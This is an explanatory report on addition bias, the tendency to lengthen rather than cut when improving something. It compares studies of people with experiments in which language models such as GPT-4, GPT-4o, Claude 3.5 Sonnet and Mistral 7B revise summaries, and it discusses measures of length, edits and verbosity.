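# Do language models lengthen text when asked to improve it? Adding and cutting in machine revision

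## Background: adding and cutting, in people and in language

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. People use these models to revise drafts by pasting in a summary, an email or an essay and asking for a better version. The result may be longer, shorter or about the same length. An additive revision has more words than the draft, and a subtractive revision has fewer. These terms describe only the word count, so a subtractive revision can contain new sentences, and an additive one can improve the draft.

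Addition bias is the narrower tendency to change things by adding even where removing would do as well or better. A student who lengthens an essay by adding a missing conclusion is not showing this bias. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) compared people with the OpenAI models GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*. They call a strategy additive if it leaves a thing with more components than it had, and subtractive if it leaves fewer. The components can be words or Lego bricks, which is why psychologists' experiments with bricks are relevant to prose.

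Whether a model adds text when asked to improve a draft is a separate question from whether it keeps to a given length or whether it is wordy in general. A model might cut a draft to exactly 100 words on request and still lengthen every draft when told only to "improve this". It might also lengthen a draft by adding facts that the reader needed. That would not be verbosity, which means using more words than the content and the reader need. And a model that pads its answers to factual questions might not pad someone else's essay, because the essay gives it a length to start from.

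In an ordinary chat, a model revises a draft by writing the whole text again, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), with the draft and the request as its input. It has to reproduce any sentence it keeps, and it cuts a sentence by skipping to the next. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. They then usually add preference training, which pushes the model towards outputs that people, or models standing in for people, rated higher, and which can end up rewarding length. A habit of adding could enter at either stage. Since the first stage draws on what people write, it makes sense to look first at how people revise.

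### What people do when they change things

Researchers who test models for addition bias have mostly copied their tasks from *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, a paper by Adams, Converse and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. The work began informally at the University of Virginia, where the team gave people Lego towers, essays, recipes, travel itineraries and miniature golf holes and watched what they changed. Leidy Klotz, one of the four researchers, told the university's news site, UVA Today, in April 2021 that people were more likely to add in almost every case. The only good exceptions came when the researchers included something really odd, such as a grilled cheese sandwich with liver.

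In one of the more formal tasks, participants had to make a grid of coloured squares symmetrical, either by filling squares in or by clearing them. Of 94 participants, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares, and three ended with the same number they started with, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*.

In the task closest to this report's subject, participants read a short article about the discovery of King Richard III's bones under a car park in Leicester and wrote a summary of it. The researchers then asked them to edit their own summaries to capture the article's ideas better. Todd Rogers and Jessica Lasky-Fink, who retell the experiment in Behavioral Scientist's *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More* (2023), report that 83 percent of participants added words. This doesn't show that they were wrong to add them, because a summary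 leaves things out by design, and people asked to capture the ideas better may reasonably put some of them back.

The Lego experiment deals with that worry because adding blocks cost money. Participants saw a figurine in front of a thick pillar. On top of the pillar, a single block at one corner held up a flat roof that was liable to tip onto the figurine. Participants could earn a dollar by making the structure steady enough to carry a masonry brick. Most people's first thought was to buy more blocks and prop up the other corners. The cheaper solution was to remove the single block so that the roof lay flat on the pillar, still clear of the figurine's head.

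Of the 197 participants, 98 heard only that each added piece would cost them ten cents, and 40 of them removed the block. The other 99 also heard that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them removed it. Mentioning that removal was free raised the share who removed the block from 41 to 61 percent.

Other experiments in the series varied how much attention people could give the problem. On grids where clearing squares was the better solution, participants were more likely to find it if they had three practice runs first, and less likely if they had to do a second task at the same time. People also favored adding outside the laboratory. When a new university leader asked for ideas to improve the university, the researchers sorted the replies and found about eight proposals to add something for every proposal to take something away.

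### Two explanations

Adams and her colleagues think that people add because they fail to think of cutting, not because they object to it. Nobody can consider every possible change to an essay or a Lego tower, so people take a shortcut. On this account, they look first for something to add, and stop if they find a change that is good enough.

The rival explanation is that people do think of removing things but like it less. Additions are visible and tend to earn credit, while deletions can seem to waste earlier work or threaten the status quo. Adams herself acknowledged in the UVA Today interview that people may conflate "more", "better" and "higher", and that additions might get more praise.

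The Lego remark was meant to test whether people overlooked removal or considered it and rejected it. The researchers quizzed participants and found that both groups already knew removal was free, so the remark only brought the option to mind. More people then removed bricks. If everyone had already considered removal and disliked it, a reminder should have had very little effect. The remark may also have hinted at what the experimenter wanted to see. The results with a distracting second task are harder to explain this way, because the distraction gave no such hint but still made people more likely to add.

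Still, 39 of the 99 people who got the reminder did not remove the block, and some of them may have trusted an addition more. Separate evidence suggests that people attach good feelings to adding. *Subtract to solve* (Neroni, 2025) used an implicit association test, which times how fast people sort words when two categories share a key. Italian students took about 0.95 seconds per item when "add" shared a key with "pleasant", and 1.54 seconds when it shared one with "unpleasant". It is less clear whether the feeling drives the behaviour. Earlier studies by Neroni and co-authors found that scores on the test predicted how people later solved problems. In the 2025 pilot, students worked on a grid where removal took fewer clicks. Of those who had just learned their own score, 45 percent mainly added, compared with 55 percent of a control group. With 59 people spread over three groups, that difference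 could easily be due to chance.

A neater test of the two explanations is to ask people to make something worse. If people add because adding feels like improvement, they should cut more when that is the goal. If they add because adding is what comes to mind, the goal should make no difference. Uhler and colleagues report that Adams's team found no difference between improving and worsening, while a later replication found fewer subtractive ideas when the goal was to improve. These results don't settle which explanation is right, and both could be true of the same person. Under either explanation, the practical lesson for anyone who writes instructions is that mentioning removal raised the share of people who removed something.

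### Replications, and where they came out weaker

*People overlook subtractive change* (Fillon, Souchet and Girandola, 2022), the replication with the later result on improving and worsening, repeated and extended the fourth study in the original paper. Participants had to come up with ideas for changes. FORRT's replication record, *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, lists the replication as successful, with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. About a fifth of the ideas were cuts, which is close to the share in the original grid task, although that was the share of people who cleared squares, not of ideas.

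Other researchers questioned the experimental materials more than the counts. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, pointed out that the instructions always used the phrase "add or subtract" and never "subtract or add". In the Lego task, the version without the reminder mentioned the price of adding but didn't mention removing, so it was not neutral. The figurine stood at the front of the tower and drew attention to a side where people could only add. The grids began with about 63 percent white squares and 37 percent green, which makes green look like the figure and white like the empty ground. If those proportions were reversed, on a green page, the preference might reverse too. Fischer and colleagues nonetheless granted that many demonstrations from different domains point the same way.

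Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, rebuilt the Lego and grid tasks to address several of these complaints. They varied whether "add" or "take away" came first and which way the tower faced, and told participants to use as few bricks or moves as possible. Their results were much weaker than the original ones. On grids with neutral patterns, adults added and removed about equally. In the Lego task, participants showed no clear preference for adding over removing. A bias appeared only when the researchers grouped people who only added with those who both added and removed, and compared them with people who only removed. This comparison favors finding a bias toward adding, because it puts two of the three possible strategies on one side.

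The order of the words in the instructions made no difference, which counts against one of Fischer's objections. In the Lego task, most of the people who added were American and most of those who removed were Swedish. On the grids, Swedish children of nine and ten added more than adults did. In a new computer game, players who had opened a series of doors by taking blocks away tended to open the next one that way too, so a little direct experience was enough to shift the habit. The samples were small (55 adults in each of the two repeated tasks), and a study of that size can miss a moderate effect. Still, addition bias in people seems to be common, and its size seems to vary a lot with the task and the person doing it.

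Meyvis and Yoon (2021), in *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving*, a commentary published alongside the original paper, argued that removal should be easier to imagine than addition in some situations, because it doesn't require thinking of anything that isn't already there. Revising a draft seems to be such a case, since all the words a writer might cut are on the page, yet people mostly added in the Richard III task.

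### Improvement and addition in English

As part of Fischer's critique, Fischer and colleagues used a statistical measure of how similar two words' contexts are. They found that "improve" scored 0.22 for similarity to "addition" and only 0.03 for similarity to "subtraction". If the word is associated more with adding, then a request to improve something already biases the answer towards adding.

In *More is Better*, Winter, Fischer and colleagues (2023) followed this up, first by counting words in a large collection of American English. "Add" occurred about 200 times as often as "subtract", and "more" 2.4 times as often as "less". In all seven pairs they chose, the word for the larger quantity was more common.

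Winter and colleagues then used word vectors to study verbs of change and improvement. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts a word appears in, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. For each verb, they measured how much closer it was to "add" and "increase" than to "subtract" and "decrease". Every synonym of "change" and "improve" on their lists, including "revise", was closer to the addition words.

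That could be true of verbs in general, so they ran the same calculation on 8,813 randomly chosen verbs and found that these also lean towards addition. Compared with those verbs, the synonyms of "change" were on average at the 81st percentile and those of "improve" at the 86th. The lean is therefore real but not extraordinary, since roughly one random verb in seven leans at least as far as the average synonym of "improve". In the University of Birmingham's *English language pushes everyone* (2023), Bodo Winter gave the example of somebody at a meeting asking for ideas to improve something, a request that already implies adding something.

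Finally, Winter and colleagues looked for the same bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They gave it the opening of a sentence, "I suggest we change this by", and recorded how probable the model made "adding" and "removing" as the next word. Then they replaced "change" with other verbs of change and with verbs of improvement. "Adding" was more probable on average after both groups of verbs, and the gap was much larger after verbs of improvement. The average log probabilities were −2.80 for "adding" and −3.83 for "removing" after verbs of change, and −2.21 and −4.83 after verbs of improvement. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, "adding" was typically about three times as probable as "removing" in the first group and about fourteen times as probable in the second.

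The jump from three to fourteen matters more than either number alone. "Adding" might come out ahead of "removing" merely because it is a more common word, but the same two words were compared in both groups, so their overall frequency cannot explain why the gap widened. The choice of verbs might explain some of the change, because the list of synonyms for "improve" included "augment" and "embellish", which come close to meaning "add".

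All this gives a reason to expect that models will add when people ask them to improve a text. A model trained to predict the next token learns the regularities of its training text, and in English text, improvement and addition often appear together. Whatever makes people add need not be present in the model. Writers who forget to cut and writers who dislike cutting would produce text with much the same pattern, and a model could learn that pattern from either group.

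This result falls well short of proving that language models lengthen text when asked to improve it. The test gave GPT-3 no draft to revise. It scored a single word in a sentence about a suggestion, and a model can assign "adding" a higher probability there and still shorten a real paragraph. Winter and colleagues ran the random-verb comparison only on the word vectors, so GPT-3's baseline is unknown. They also studied only English and left open whether other languages show the same tendency. The chat models that people now use for revision have had further training on human ratings, which could strengthen or weaken a habit learned from text.

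## How to measure whether a revision adds or cuts

Comparing the word counts of a draft and its revision shows whether that revision got longer. Measuring whether a model tends to lengthen text requires many revisions of the same draft, all requested in exactly the same words, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and may lengthen the draft on one run and shorten it on the next. The next step is to count the words in each revision and compare the results with what people do to the same draft when given the same request.

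The prompt's wording has to stay fixed because a small change can change the result a lot. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo edit summaries it had just written. The edited version was longer in 1.6 percent of cases when the prompt called the summary the model's own, and in 38.4 percent when the prompt attributed it to someone else.

The revisions should also come from many drafts. A thousand revisions of one paragraph can show precisely how a model revises that paragraph, but if the paragraph is thin, a model that usually cuts may add to it every time. Uhler and colleagues, for instance, used a single article and a single summary in all their summary experiments. With many drafts, a researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling them. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) do this with short prompts in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* They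 draw a new set of prompts at random from the old set, allowing repeats, and recompute the result. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

### Four measures

Call the number of words in the original W₀ and the number in the revision W₁. Comparing the two texts word by word also gives the number of words inserted, I, and the number deleted, D. Then:

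- length ratio = W₁ / W₀
- net change = W₁ − W₀ = I − D
- gross change = I + D
- share lengthened = 100 × (revisions with W₁ greater than W₀) / (all revisions)

The share lengthened describes a set of revisions, while the other measures describe a single one and need averaging.

Suppose a model revises a 100-word paragraph ten times. Nine revisions add 2 words each, and one cuts 30. The share of revisions that lengthen the text is 90 percent, but the mean net change is (9 × 2 − 30) / 10, or −1.2 words. Readers who see only the share will reach the opposite conclusion from readers who see only the mean. The median change of +2 words is more informative than either because it shows that the typical revision hardly changed the length.

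Many studies report only whether a revision is longer or shorter. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared abstracts with rewrites by two models and counted a rewrite as longer or shorter if its word count changed at all. This rule is adequate for finding out whether a model tends to add or cut, but it counts one extra word the same as fifty.

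Averaging length ratios can also mislead. If a model doubles a 50-word email and cuts a 1,000-word essay to 900 words, the ratios are 2.0 and 0.9, and their mean is 1.45. But the two texts together went from 1,050 words to 1,000, a ratio of 0.95. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, add up the words before dividing so that short documents don't get too much weight. That makes sense for estimating how much a reader will have to read, but the median ratio is better for questions about the typical draft.

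Now suppose a single revision of the same 100-word paragraph inserts 60 words and deletes 58. The net change is +2 words and the length ratio is 1.02, so by length alone the paragraph looks untouched. But the gross change is 118 words, and only 42 of the original 100 remain. A similar balance appears in *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, where students correcting automatic summaries inserted a median of 45 words and deleted a median of 46.

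Martin and Van Durme measured both length and how much of the old text was kept when they compared ways of updating a report with new sources. When a model wrote a new report from all the sources, it was 1.2 times as long as the old one and kept 37 percent of the old text, mostly by coincidence. Their own method, which fits new facts into the existing sections, made the report 4.7 times as long and kept 96 percent of the old text. The length ratio alone therefore doesn't show how much of a text was rewritten.

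Their word edit rate is similar to gross change. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the original. A substitution counts as one edit, whereas gross change counts it as a deletion and an insertion. In the example above, the edit rate could be as low as 60 percent if most of the new words directly replace old ones. Both measures can exaggerate the rewriting when a sentence simply moves, because a word-by-word comparison usually records a deletion in one place and an insertion in another.

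### Counting sentences

Word counts don't show where the words came from or went. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, dealt with this by aligning each original sentence with its counterpart in the revision, using a program first developed to match sentences in a text with those in its translation. They then sorted the matches into six categories:

| Category | Original sentences | Revised sentences |
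|---|---|---|
| Copied or rephrased | one | one |
| Split | one | several |
| Merged | several | one |
| Fused | several | several |
| Deleted | one | none |
| Added | none | one |

A model can shorten a text by dropping a paragraph, or by merging pairs of sentences and keeping nearly all the content. A word count does not distinguish between the two. In the revisions that Huber and Niklaus examined most closely, which were by Meta's Llama 3.1, merging was much more common than deletion.

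Counting matched sentences misses words added within a sentence. A sentence that grows from 10 words to 25 still matches one original sentence, so it falls in the same category as an unchanged one. Sentence counts are best used alongside word counts, which would catch the extra 15 words.

Neither count gives the number of decisions an editor made. Changing "the committee made a decision" to "the committee decided" takes several insertions and deletions but is a single revision. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) therefore groups adjacent operations that serve one purpose into a unit. Martin and Van Durme use a rougher measure that doesn't require judging purpose. They count the unbroken stretches of new text that a reviewer would have to approve. The report written from scratch had 56 of these stretches, while the report their method updated had about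 20, despite containing far more new words.

### The human baseline

When people revised their own summaries of the Richard III article, 83 percent lengthened them, so a model that lengthens 85 percent of summaries is only slightly more likely to do so than people are. The human baseline shows how much of the lengthening comes from the task itself, but not whether the lengthening was justified, since people and models may make the same mistake.

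*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars as a baseline. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and comments. The comparison is imperfect because the students revised their own work while the models revised someone else's, but it is much closer than comparing a model's essays with unrelated human ones.

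The researchers also compared each word's share of the text before and after revision, using a score that is zero when the shares are identical. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while general revisions by Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, averaged 0.476. The score does not measure length, so a revision that repeated the whole essay twice would score zero. It is useful for detecting replaced vocabulary when a revision has hardly changed the length.

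Keystrokes give a more detailed baseline for how people revise. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 sessions in which people edited computer science abstracts. They classed 28 percent of the typing bursts as expansion, 23 percent as pruning, 30 percent as substitution and 19 percent as restructuring. People added and cut at similar rates, which a final word count would largely hide. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the same passages, the models made wider changes than the people had, even when told to keep to the same scope.

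Comparing the changes that a model and a human each made to the original text is fairer than scoring how similar their revisions are. Both revisions share most of the original, so they look alike whatever the model did. *Excision Score* (2025) gives the example of a model that should replace one word and instead replaces a different one. BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping words, can still give this failure the top score.

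### Choices that can reverse the result

Two careful studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they set up the task differently. The most obvious difference is probably the length of the original text. A two-sentence argument has little to cut and plenty of room for an example, while a long essay usually contains some repetition to cut. Huber and Niklaus found that models shortened the essays in their collection but lengthened very short argumentative texts by about 40 percent.

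For summaries, it also matters whether the prompt includes the source document. If it does, as in the experiments by Uhler and colleagues, the model can restore facts that the summary left out. Otherwise, it must either rephrase the summary or bring in material from elsewhere.

The share of revisions that lengthen a text depends on whether the researcher counts those that leave its length unchanged. If 30 of 100 revisions are longer, 20 are shorter and 50 are the same length, the share lengthened is 30 percent with the unchanged ones included and 60 percent without them. Uhler and colleagues dropped unchanged cases because they wanted to classify every case as additive or subtractive. That is reasonable for comparing the two directions, but it excludes anyone who left the text alone, so the result is not the share of all revisions that grew.

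Uhler and colleagues also restricted the length of the new summaries. In one condition, a summary could not be within 12 words of the original length. In another, it had to be at least 6 words shorter or at least 18 words longer, which made cutting the easier option. Such a rule changes how people revise, since someone who would have trimmed three words must now cut more or start adding. It also affects the comparison with the model, because it did not constrain both equally in practice. Given the same instructions, about three quarters of the people obeyed the rule, but 520 of GPT-4o's 540 summaries broke it.

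Example revisions in the prompt can also affect whether a model adds or cuts. Researchers often include a few to show the model what they want, and Huber and Niklaus used three in the runs they analysed in most depth. If the revisions in the examples are shorter than the originals, the model may cut text to match them. Running the same drafts without examples, or with examples in which the revisions are longer, would show how much the result depends on them.

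Finally, the evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the revision. Suppose a model trims a 76-word summary to 72 words but opens with "Here is an improved version of your summary:". Those 8 words bring the output to 80, so a program that counts everything will record an additive revision. Remarks to the user should be removed before counting. Headings are harder to classify because they stay in the text and readers have to read them. Llama 3.1 often added them to student essays, according to Huber and Niklaus. The safest approach is to report the word count both with and without headings.

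### Longer is not the same as wordier

None of these measures shows whether the extra words were useful. A revision can even get shorter by dropping facts while keeping all the padding. Measuring verbosity therefore requires estimating how much content the text has.

One way to estimate a revision's density is to divide its number of facts by its number of words. A 100-word draft with 10 facts has a density of 0.10. A 130-word revision with 13 facts is longer but equally dense. If the revision has 130 words but still only 10 facts, its density falls to 0.077, and the extra words need some other justification, such as making a difficult step clearer. A 70-word revision with 5 facts is the shortest of these versions but also the least dense, at 0.071.

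Martin and Van Durme's experiments on Wikipedia articles show why it is useful to measure the facts a revision covers as well as its length. Two of their methods each made articles 2.3 times as long on average. The revised articles covered about 72 percent of the facts in foreign-language articles when the model worked from the raw text of those articles, and 89 percent when it worked from a list of facts that the English article lacked.

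The number of facts counted in a text depends on the method. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about government services, found that models generally split a text into two or three more facts than people did. A comparison should therefore use the same method on the draft and the revision. The benchmark defines verbosity as the number of claims in an answer minus the number in a reference answer. This measures extra information rather than length, because an answer that takes twice as many words to make the same claims gets the same score.

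Text can also be too dense. Da Silva and colleagues score writing for "economy", and both filler words and tightly packed strings of nouns lower the score. A revision that cuts every short connecting word may score well on facts per word but be harder to read.

Padding is easier to measure in answers to simple questions. Borisov and colleagues write the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, then count how many more characters a model's answer has. If the shortest answer is "Paris", then "The capital of France is Paris." has 26 characters too many. They count characters because different models divide text into tokens differently, and they take medians so that a few very long answers don't skew the result. This method can't be applied directly to revision because most drafts have no agreed shortest version. Ghafari and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, don't need one because they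 have a language model compress the answer and remove words from it. The more an answer can shrink without losing its meaning, the more padding it had. Borisov and colleagues object that the score then depends on which model does the compressing.

The remaining option is to ask readers which words could be cut. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, had professional copy-editors mark faulty passages in news articles and answers, including passages with too little information. Between 64 and 80 percent of the marked passages overlapped between editors. But their agreement was close to chance on whether a whole text was "slop", meaning low-quality text that people associate with AI. This is only indirect evidence, because the marks covered many faults besides padding, but it suggests asking readers to strike out specific words instead of rating a revision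 as wordy or concise. The share of words they strike out can then be compared between the draft and the revision.

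## Experiments in which models edit a short summary

Two groups of researchers have had language models edit a short summary hundreds of times and counted how often it got longer, with conflicting results. In the experiments by Uhler and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4o lengthened the summary almost every time they were asked to "improve" it. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili found that two of their three models usually shortened it. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and much newer ones have since replaced them. The studies are still useful because the task resembles what people ask of chatbots every day, and several of the likely reasons for the conflict would apply to any model.

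### One summary and two banned ranges

Uhler and colleagues chose a 2015 news article about a water-bombing aircraft that had arrived in Australia ahead of the bushfire season. They paired it with a 76-word summary from a German website that offers materials for teaching English. People and models saw both texts.

The prompt gave the summary's word count and banned a range of lengths. In one condition, the edited summary "MUST NOT be between 64 and 88 words long", which made cutting and adding equally hard. In the other, the banned range ran from 70 to 94 words, which made cutting easier.

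The verb in the prompt also varied. GPT-4 was asked to either "edit" or "improve" the summary. For GPT-4o, the neutral verb was "change" rather than "edit", and the prompt used the verb four times instead of twice. This comparison follows up the finding by Winter and colleagues that English verbs of improvement are associated more with adding than with cutting.

The table gives the share of edits that lengthened the summary in each condition. Each GPT-4 percentage is based on 85 trials, each GPT-4o percentage on 135 trials, and each human percentage on 83 to 119 people.

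| Model | Verb | Banned range | Model lengthened | People lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first experiment | edit | 64–88 | 78% | 57% |
| GPT-4, first experiment | edit | 70–94 | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-4, second experiment | edit | 64–88 | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-4, second experiment | improve | 64–88 | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | change | 64–88 | 99% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | change | 70–94 | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | improve | 64–88 | 99% | 69% |
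| GPT-4o | improve | 70–94 | 100% | 56% |

In every condition, both models lengthened the summary more often than people did. When the verb was "improve" rather than "change", the share of trials in which GPT-4 lengthened the summary rose from 76 to 96 percent. GPT-4o's share rose from 93 to 99.6 percent across both ranges combined. Nearly all of that increase came from the range of 70 to 94 words, because in the other range GPT-4o lengthened the summary in 133 of 135 trials even with "change".

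The effect of the verb on people is less certain. In the GPT-4 study, 65 percent of people lengthened the summary under "edit" and 73 percent under "improve", a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two groups of people who got the same "edit" prompt in separate experiments also differed by eight points (57 and 65 percent). In the GPT-4o study, the share rose from 48 to 63 percent over both ranges, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Uhler and colleagues suggest that repeating the verb four times made people notice it. The groups were also more than twice as large, so a real difference was easier to detect.

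People cut more often when the rule made cutting easier. GPT-4 did the opposite, lengthening the summary in 91 percent of trials under that rule, compared with 78 percent otherwise. GPT-4o behaved like people when asked to "change" the summary, lengthening it in 88 percent of trials instead of 99, but when asked to "improve" it, the model lengthened it in all 135 trials, even though cutting was supposed to be easier.

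In their preprint, which covers only GPT-4, Uhler and colleagues call the model's response to the easier cut irrational, which seems too strong. For a person, deleting six words is less work than thinking of 18 new ones. GPT-4 has to write out the whole summary either way, and a shorter one always takes fewer tokens, whichever range the prompt bans. The new range therefore mostly changed two numbers in the prompt and didn't change GPT-4's effort in the way it changed a person's.

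### How much the models added

Uhler and colleagues report how often the summary grew, but not by how many words. They also report how many results fell outside the banned range, which is enough to work out limits on the growth.

With the verb "change" and a range of 64 to 88 words, GPT-4o made 133 of the 135 edited summaries longer than the 76-word original. Only 5 of the 135 fell outside the range, so at least 128 had between 77 and 88 words, an increase of at most 12 words. Under "improve", the same reasoning gives at least 123 of 134. An 88-word summary has a length ratio of 1.16, so GPT-4o usually added less than a sixth of the original length, about a clause or a short sentence.

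The range of 70 to 94 words gives a looser limit. GPT-4o lengthened 254 of 270 summaries in those conditions, and at least 250 of them grew by 18 words or fewer.

GPT-4 added more. When asked to "improve" the summary, it produced 82 longer versions and 3 shorter ones, and 57 of the 85 were outside the banned range. At most 3 of those 57 were shorter, so at least 54 had grown by 13 or more words, to 89 or more.

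The table applies this calculation to every model tested with the range of 64 to 88 words in the experiments that varied the verb. It gives lower and upper limits for large additions because the published counts don't separate results above the range from those below it.

| Who edited, and the verb | Lengthened | Grew by 13 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, edit | 76% | 0–18% |
| People, edit | 65% | 47–65% |
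| GPT-4, improve | 96% | 64–67% |
| People, improve | 73% | 60–73% |
| GPT-4o, change | 99% | 2–4% |
| People, change | 55% | 34–55% |
| GPT-4o, improve | 99% | 7–8% |
| People, improve (GPT-4o study) | 69% | 42–69% |

GPT-4o lengthened the summary 99 percent of the time, more often than people did, but it usually added only a little. Large additions were at least five times as common among people as in GPT-4o's output. This difference doesn't show that people are wordier, because a person who wanted to add something and also obey the prompt had to add at least 13 words.

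Asking GPT-4 to "improve" a summary seems to have affected how much it added even more than how often it lengthened the text. The share of summaries it lengthened rose by 20 points, while the number with large additions rose from at most 15 of 85 to at least 54. When asked to "improve", GPT-4 made large additions about as often as people did.

When asked to "improve" the summary, GPT-4o lengthened it slightly more often than GPT-4 did, but added much less text. The change of model may not be the only reason. The GPT-4o trials also used a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, and they repeated the verb more often.

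### What the word rule may have done

Oddly, GPT-4o broke the length rule in nearly every trial. Uhler and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble with negation, so that "MUST NOT be between" works roughly like "must be between". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in recent models. Adding "not" to a question didn't change the answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, so a model might give "Madrid" as a city that is *not* the capital of Spain. Those were short factual questions, which are very different from a rule about length, but the result makes the suspicion plausible.

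If the models treated the banned range as a target, that could explain GPT-4's strange response to the easier cut. The range from 64 to 88 has as many lengths below 76 as above it, while the range from 70 to 94 has 6 below and 18 above. A model aiming for a length inside the range would therefore lengthen the summary more often with the higher range, as GPT-4 did. GPT-4o doesn't fit this account, because under "change" it lengthened the summary less often with the higher range. GPT-4 under "improve" doesn't fit well either. Its summaries fell outside the range in two thirds of trials, although the rule was the same apart from the word "improved".

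It's also possible that the length rule had little effect and the models would have made similarly small additions without it. There were no trials without a length rule, so we can't tell these explanations apart. GPT-4o's additions may therefore not be as small when an ordinary request leaves length open.

The missing control group affects the human figures as well. Uhler and colleagues point out in the preprint that a banned range reminds people that they could shorten the text, and in earlier studies such reminders made people cut more. Without such a rule, 83 percent of participants in the study by Adams and colleagues lengthened their summaries. Those people were editing their own summaries of a different article, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between GPT-4o and people might be narrower if the instruction were simply "improve this".

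Uhler and colleagues excluded summaries whose length hadn't changed. This hardly affects the results for the models, because it removed only 5 of GPT-4o's 545 summaries and 12 of GPT-4's 352. In the human sample for the GPT-4o study, they excluded 334 of 776 people, for reasons that included unchanged length, signs of outside help and failed attention checks. The human percentages describe only the people who remained, and those excluded may have edited differently.

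The biggest limit is that the models edited the same 76-word summary in all 880 trials, so the significance tests apply only to that summary. Nobody rated the edited versions for quality either. A summary this short leaves out much of the news story, and with the article in the prompt, an extra clause might well be an improvement. Uhler and colleagues themselves caution against treating every addition as a fault.

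A second task in the same study, making a text version of the grid symmetrical, gives some evidence that GPT-4o's habit of adding wasn't only a response to facts missing from the summary. GPT-4 got only 8 of 340 answers right and added boxes in 46 to 69 percent of trials, depending on the condition. GPT-4o added boxes in at least 94 percent of trials in every condition. About two thirds of the answers it drew as a grid were symmetrical, and 95 percent of those added boxes, compared with 47 percent of correct human answers.

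### Models that shortened their summaries

Santagata and De Nobili used a longer source, the roughly 500-word introduction to Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small model Mistral 7B each summarised it 1,000 times. The researchers then gave each model one of its own summaries in a separate request and asked it to edit the summary "with the goal of improving how well you summarized the text". A second version of the prompt attributed the summary to someone else. Neither version mentioned length.

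| Model | Lengthened its "own" summary | Lengthened "someone else's" summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.4% | 75.1% |

Only Mistral lengthened most of its summaries. But the abstract of *More is More* gives only Mistral's figures from this task, as evidence of addition bias. The body of the paper notes that the other two models favoured reduction. Someone who read only the abstract would get the wrong idea of the summary task, in which four of the six results point towards cutting.

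When the prompt called the summary someone else's, the share of revisions that lengthened it rose by 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16 for Mistral, but fell by about one point for Claude. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have responded to "how well you summarized" as if it were a request to condense the text again, but the experiment can't confirm that. The label has no bearing on length, yet changing it affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's result more than switching from "edit" to "improve" affected GPT-4's.

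Santagata and De Nobili report no word counts, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have cut three words each time or half the summary. In all six cases, the shares of longer and shorter edits add up to exactly 100 percent, although some edits would normally keep the same word count by chance. Santagata and De Nobili do not explain how they classified those edits. Every prompt also included an instruction to imagine being a regular person answering a question for a scientific study, which few people would add when they want a summary edited. The starting summaries varied, but they all came from a single article.

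### The other tasks in the same study

The summary task was the exception in *More is More*, as the same models mostly added in the other tasks. When Santagata and De Nobili asked for "abb" to be made into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, the models nearly always added an "a" to get "abba", although removing the "a" to get "bb" also works. The share of additions was 99.5 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 percent for Claude and about 98 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. "Abba" is a much more familiar word than "bb", which could explain some of this preference. With "abab", Llama's additions fell to 67 percent.

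In the Lego task, the models had to make a tower of five bricks and a tower of four the same height using the fewest pieces. Claude added a brick to the shorter tower in all 1,000 answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76 percent of its valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick from the taller tower 98 percent of the time. Removing a brick is arguably the better answer, since it uses no new pieces.

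Two other tasks are less informative about revision. In one, models chose which arithmetic operation to perform on two random numbers, and addition and multiplication counted as additive. In the other, a ham and cheese sandwich also contained banana, chocolate or pineapple. Llama 3.1 70B always removed the odd ingredient and did nothing else, and Claude usually did the same, while GPT-3.5 Turbo often removed it and added something else.

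GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always added a letter to "abb" but almost never lengthened a summary described in the prompt as its own. Claude added a brick every time but shortened most of its summaries. A model's addition bias therefore varies by task, and its behavior on a Lego puzzle is a poor guide to whether it will lengthen a summary.

### Does the starting amount explain the conflict?

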